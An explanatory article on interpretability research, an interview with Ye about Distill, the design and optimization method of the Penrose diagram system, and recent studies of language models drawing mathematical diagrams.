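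*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines transcoders, which are learned substitutes for a layer of neurons. In the later layers of the models tested, roughly half of a transcoder's activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as learned features when the researchers looked only at the strongest activations, but noticeably harder over the full range. If image networks behave the same way, semantic dictionaries would be least reliable where a neuron is only weakly active, because their pictures show what activates it most.

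The largest of these studies, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), shows how the role of attribution has changed. The researchers scored neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by the size of activation times gradient on ten million pieces of text, and grouped those that often scored highly together. They then tested each group by switching neurons off. One group of six makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel after "an". Switching off those six changed most predictions substantially, but most changed very little when the researchers instead switched off the other 86,000 or so neurons in the same six layers, except for four that are active almost everywhere.

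Removing any one of the six did almost nothing, because the others compensated. Scores for single neurons can't show this kind of interaction, and Shilov and colleagues found it only by intervening. They and Arora and colleagues use attribution to list candidates for testing, whereas the 2018 displays presented the scores themselves as the explanation. The list is also far from complete, because the groups could account for even one layer's contribution in only 10.3% of new texts.

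### Ye on explanation and running code

Ye discussed the article with Krouse nine months after it appeared, in an episode of Future of Coding dated 5 December 2018. Krouse, who admired Distill, said that science rewards people who discover things and neglects those who explain them. Ye answered that discovery is "fundamentally tied to explanation" and that nobody can separate the two. Ye also recommended an essay by Olah on the thinking behind the journal.

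Krouse then asked whether Ye would go on making explorable explanations, which are articles with parts that readers can manipulate. Ye was not committed to them and would use one only if it suited the concept, because "readers don't want to explore". Ye recalled a statistic, perhaps from the New York Times, that few readers engage with the interactive parts of an article compared with those who read an insight stated outright. That is a vague source for a general claim, although Krouse admitted to behaving this way. If the claim is true, few readers of the Distill article would see the links between layers, which appear only when a reader points at something.

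Ye was more interested in software as rhetoric, or arguing with a working program. Their first example was Bail Bloc, a program from The New Inquiry that uses volunteers' computers to mine cryptocurrency and spends the proceeds on bail for people in jail. An essay accompanied it, and Ye admired how quickly the argument had an effect. Ye thought "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" was an even better example because "they" had released notebooks in which a reader could immediately reproduce the results and change them. Ye's use of "they" rather than "we" fits the modest credit Ye receives in the article.

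Ye also saw no need to choose between influential demonstrations and widely used tools, since one often contributes to the other. Their example was Ed Catmull, who worked on a famous early computer animation of a hand and later co-founded Pixar.

The notebooks have become harder to run, which is a practical weakness of arguing in code. In 2018 Olah and Satyanarayan could promise that readers only had to click a button, with no setup. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, now lists Lucid as archived, with its last change in February 2023. The notebook on groups of neurons is written for Python 2, which its developers stopped supporting in 2020, so readers can still study the code but probably can't run it without fixing it.

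## How Penrose turns mathematical statements into diagrams

Ye was already working on the diagram system Penrose when the Distill article appeared. The idea was Keenan Crane's. New doctoral students in computer science at Carnegie Mellon meet dozens of professors before choosing an adviser. Ye arrived wanting to do research on both language and images but, as they told Krouse, didn't know what that research would be. Crane proposed on the spot that they combine Ye's knowledge of languages with his own knowledge of mathematics and graphics. Jonathan Aldrich and Joshua Sunshine joined after hearing the idea.

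In Carnegie Mellon University's *Visualizations Poised to Enrich Teaching, Scientific Communication* (2020), Crane described the long-term aim as dropping an old mathematics textbook into a computer and getting an illustrated one back. Ye, Ni and colleagues reported in *Penrose* (2020) that recent mathematics papers had on average only one figure every ten pages.

### Why Penrose starts from text

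Ye acknowledged to Krouse that most people would design diagram software as a drawing tool. They preferred text partly because mathematicians already have a notation and can type roughly what they would write. Text also keeps the mathematics separate from any one picture. If someone draws sets as circles in a drawing tool, the file contains only circles, and the computer can't redraw the sets as a tree. Ye and colleagues added that a drawing tool helps only people who already know how to picture the idea. They conceded that using text makes it harder for artists and designers to contribute.

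Ye told Krouse that symbols can give rigour without understanding. Ye also quoted the mathematician Michael Atiyah's remark that algebra is the devil's offer of a marvellous machine in return for giving up geometry, and said it basically summed up their opinion. They didn't treat pictures as the only remedy, since intuition and visualization "often coincide, but often don't". Ye draws on paper because they find it hard to hold an image in their head.

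Krouse objected that a student using Penrose would have to learn the notation before seeing any pictures. Ye replied that going from pictures to notation was outside the project's scope, but that students who have the notation often don't know which cases matter. For a statement that one set is a subset of another, Penrose could draw the case where the two are equal, which a student might overlook.

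### How experts draw diagrams

Ye was the third of five authors on *How Domain Experts Create Conceptual Diagrams and Implications for Tool Design* (Ma'ayan, Ni and colleagues, 2020), a study of how people make diagrams. The researchers interviewed 18 people who often made diagrams with software. Fourteen were academics or doctoral students, mostly in mathematics and computer science, and the others included a school mathematics teacher. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes, and many participants talked through their own diagrams. The researchers held interviews in small batches until new ones added nothing, and sorted the transcripts into themes.

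Participants had to decide what each thing should look like and then choose a tool to draw it. Some followed the conventions of their field, and others invented a new picture, usually by sketching on paper. Drawing programs show changes immediately and make the whole picture easy to arrange. Programming languages let people place shapes exactly and automate repetition, but they have to run the code to see the result. One participant had written a program that could produce a new version of a diagram in 15 seconds instead of four hours. Another spent 80% of the time "fighting with LaTeX".

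Few participants had a good way to reuse old work. One kept colour codes and line widths in a text file, and another kept almost every diagram they had made in one long document. Many described their diagrams by relations such as "bigger" or "overlapping", but their software required exact positions and sizes.

Ma'ayan and colleagues concluded that diagram tools should make exploration easy, let people save and reuse their ways of representing ideas, respond immediately, and accept the subject's vocabulary. Penrose is strongest on representation and vocabulary. They also warned that people often lose control of a diagram when software works out the layout, a concern that fairly applies to Penrose. The study isn't independent support for the system, because four of its authors were developing Penrose and wrote their first questions to inform its design.

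### Three programs for one statement

A Penrose diagram needs three programs, each in its own domain-specific language. The Domain program, which Ye called Element in 2018, lists the types of object in a field and the relations between them. The Substance program contains the mathematical statements, and the Style program describes how to draw them. Ye compared Substance to HTML, which holds a web page's content, and Style to CSS, which controls its appearance. Ye told Krouse that the whole group made these design decisions.

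Take the statement "B is a subset of A":

- **Domain** declares a type, `Set`, and a relation between two sets, `IsSubset`. It also lets users write `B ⊂ A` instead of `IsSubset(B, A)`. It doesn't define what a set is or what being a subset means.
- **Substance** contains `Set A, B` and `B ⊂ A`. It has no circles, colours or coordinates.
- **Style** has a rule for every set, which draws a disc and a label. The label must stay inside the disc and should be near its centre. Another rule covers every pair in which one set is a subset of the other. The subset's disc must be smaller than the other disc and lie inside it, without covering the other disc's label.

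The keyword `ensure` marks a constraint the diagram must meet, and `encourage` marks an objective it should satisfy as well as it can. Here the only objective is to centre the labels. With a different Style program, the same two lines of Substance produce a tree. This is useful when many sets are nested, because discs soon become too small to read.

### From statement to optimization problem

The compiler first checks that the three programs fit together. It then goes through the Style rules and finds the objects that match each one. The rule for sets matches twice, once for A and once for B, so the compiler creates two discs and two labels. The subset rule matches once. After this step, the problem involves only shapes, whose positions and sizes are still unknown. Each disc has a centre (two numbers) and a radius, and each label has a position (two numbers), so there are ten unknowns.

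Wen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feynman*, a paper whose authors include members of the Penrose team, write out the problem that Penrose then solves. Call the list of unknown numbers p. Each objective becomes a function E(p), which is lower for better layouts. Each constraint becomes a function P(p), which is zero if the layout meets the constraint and positive if it doesn't. Penrose has to

minimise E₁(p) + E₂(p) + … subject to P₁(p) + P₂(p) + … = 0

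No P can be negative, so the sum is zero only when the layout meets every constraint.

Penrose usually has no valid layout to start from. It therefore uses an exterior point method, which starts with an invalid layout and pushes it towards a valid one. The method replaces the constraints with penalties and solves a series of problems of the form

minimise E₁(p) + E₂(p) + … + c × (P₁(p)² + P₂(p)² + …)

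with a larger c each time. For each problem Penrose uses L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that moves downhill and uses the slopes at recent points to choose its next step. The software computes the slopes automatically, which works only if every function in the Style program has one.

Penrose begins with several random layouts and continues with the most promising. A new random start can produce a different diagram of the same statement. Ye and colleagues considered this useful because varied examples can help people build intuition.

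### Two discs

Suppose A's disc has radius 10, B's has radius 4, and their centres start 8 apart. The far edge of B is 8 + 4 = 12 from A's centre, so B sticks out by 2. If d is the distance between the centres, the containment constraint is

P = max(0, d + 4 − 10)

This equals 2 when d is 8, and 0 whenever d is 6 or less.

With c = 1, the penalty is 2² = 4. Its slope is 2 × P = 4, so moving the discs closer together lowers it. Suppose only B moves, with each step a quarter of the slope. The first step reduces d by 1, from 8 to 7. The slope is now 2, so the next step takes d to 6.5, and the one after that to 6.25. The part sticking out halves each time, and B ends up just inside A. L-BFGS computes better steps than this, and Penrose can also enlarge A or shrink B.

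The larger values of c matter when an objective pulls against a constraint. Suppose a Style program also encouraged the centres to be 8 apart, with the objective (d − 8)². Penrose would then minimise (d − 8)² + c × (d − 6)² for d above 6, and B would stick out by 2/(1 + c):

| c | Distance between centres | B sticks out by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.18 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 6.002 | 0.002 |

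At c = 1, the layout is an even compromise between the objective and the constraint. As c grows, the constraint takes priority, and the objective only determines which valid layout Penrose produces.

Ye told Krouse that the same mechanism would protect a diagram from careless editing. If a user dragged a point out of a set that should contain it, Penrose would solve the problem again and push the point back in.

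### What the 2020 paper tested

Ye and colleagues illustrated six subjects: sets, functions, geometry, linear algebra, meshes (surfaces made of triangles) and the paths of light rays. In geometry, they drew the same statements on a flat plane, on a sphere and in hyperbolic space by changing only the Style program. They also drew Euclid's proof of Pythagoras's theorem in three styles, one imitating Oliver Byrne's coloured edition of 1847. The three styles shared about 500 lines of Style code, and each needed fewer than 100 more.

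The researchers aimed for Penrose to generate each diagram within ten seconds, and 70% of the paper's figures met that target. Some took up to a few minutes. Optimization took most of the time, especially when every label had to be kept away from every other label. They expected to speed it up, because their general-purpose solver was simple and untuned.

In a stress test, Penrose drew a diagram for each of 2,000 randomly generated Substance programs about sets. But 1,058 of the programs contained contradictory constraints, so their diagrams had to be wrong. The test shows that the software keeps running on bad input, but not how often a sensible program gets a good diagram.

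Ye and colleagues compared Penrose with other tools only on design. TikZ, a drawing language for LaTeX, can draw almost anything but requires low-level instructions. Mathematica and GeoGebra accept ordinary mathematics but offer mostly ready-made types of picture. GraphViz lays out networks automatically but does little else. The paper has no user study or timed comparison, so its claim that novices can use Penrose rests on the design. Ye and colleagues left ease of learning to future work.

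### Limits and the authors' answers

Someone has to write a Style program for each subject, which takes knowledge of mathematics, illustration and programming. Ye and colleagues pointed to LaTeX, where a few experts write packages and most people just use them. That plan is reasonable, but it depends on experts writing the Style programs. The 2020 version also had a fixed list of constraints and objectives, so even an expert couldn't define a new one in Style. Its developers saw no major obstacle to adding this later.

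The optimizer can fail because the problem is too hard or the statements contradict each other. Penrose then prints an error message but still shows the picture. Ye and colleagues thought a failed diagram could be instructive. In their example, a point had to be inside A but outside B, although A was a subset of B, and the drawing helped show why this is impossible.

In *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (2024), researchers outside the project counted the same behaviour as a fault. They pointed to a Penrose demonstration whose Style program assumes that two intersecting sets never contain each other, and showed Penrose drawing a situation that can't exist. The objection is strong in formal methods, where people often look at examples to find errors in a specification and a tidy picture could lead them to dismiss a warning.

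Even when a Penrose diagram meets every constraint, a person must judge whether it conveys the right idea. Ye and colleagues acknowledged this, comparing Penrose to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding them. Penrose likewise translates statements without reasoning about them, and its users remain responsible for the notation, the visual representation and the meaning. The researchers had Penrose generate many layouts so that users could choose the one that looked best.

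### Penrose since 2020

When the paper came out, Ye and colleagues warned on the project's website that Penrose wasn't ready for public use. It is now open-source and runs in a browser or from the command line. The Penrose blog describes a later feature that divides layout into stages, because optimization can become complicated even for simple diagrams. The Penrose 3.0 announcement mentions the first LaTeX document illustrated entirely with the system, a tutorial by Crane on the walk on stars algorithm. The team also released Bloom, a library for interactive diagrams.

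In an undated post, Sunshine wrote about leading the team. Ye is not one of the two current members listed on the Penrose website, who are the doctoral student Yiliang (Leo) Liang and the undergraduate Kyle Lee.

### Language models that draw diagrams

Users can now also get a diagram by describing it in English to a language model and asking for drawing code, without needing a Style program. In *Math-Vision Diagrams*, Kashyap, Byadarhaly and colleagues (2026) used 2,920 descriptions of diagrams from mathematics competitions to test nine models that write code and two that generate images directly. Depending on the model, 70.7% to 100% of attempts produced an image.

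The images broadly resembled the originals, but their lines rarely fell in the same places. The best model's average overlap was 9.5%, though even a perfect copy would score badly if it were shifted slightly. Kashyap and colleagues inspected GPT-5.4's output and found that its code often ran without error but contained miscalculated coordinates, so the diagram was wrong. Penrose users avoid this particular mistake because they never write coordinates in Substance.

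Peng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Is Not Drawing*, asked five models to draw the figures for 954 olympiad geometry problems in a language called Asymptote. On average, only 36.14% of the programs ran. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the five, also judged the resulting pictures, including its own, against human-made ones and gave them an average of 46.58 out of 100. Giving the models the full solution didn't improve the pictures, and Peng and colleagues concluded that solving a problem and drawing it are separate abilities.

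The low success rate may have more to do with Asymptote than with geometry. Both studies tested Kimi K2.5. At most 31% of its Asymptote programs ran, while at least 70.7% of every model's programs ran in the test by Kashyap and colleagues, which used other drawing languages. The models in both studies date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. Neither study tested Penrose, and both scored each drawing against a single reference picture, which suits Penrose's approach poorly because one statement can have many correct diagrams.

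Wen and colleagues combined the two approaches in Feynman. A language model lists facts about a subject, such as important chemical reactions, and writes a Substance program for each. Penrose draws the result, and other models criticise it so that the first can revise its program. Using GPT-4o-mini, an older, cheap model, the researchers produced 10,693 programs for under $400. Penrose drew each in ten layouts, making 106,930 diagrams.

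They also compared Feynman with two other systems on five prompts, taking the best of three attempts from each rival. AutomaTikZ, a model trained to write TikZ, produced working code for only three of the prompts. The image generator Flux-Pro never produced legible text that matched the request. A test with five prompts and old models is too limited to show that Penrose beats current language models. Legible text was also a weakness of Feynman's diagrams. In a separate test, the models acting as judges gave them 30.9 for it, against an average of 65.4 over five criteria.

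Other researchers divide the work in a similar way for geometry. In *GeoLoom* (2025), a language model translates an English description into a formal language, and a solver then sets the coordinates by shifting the points at random to reduce constraint violations.
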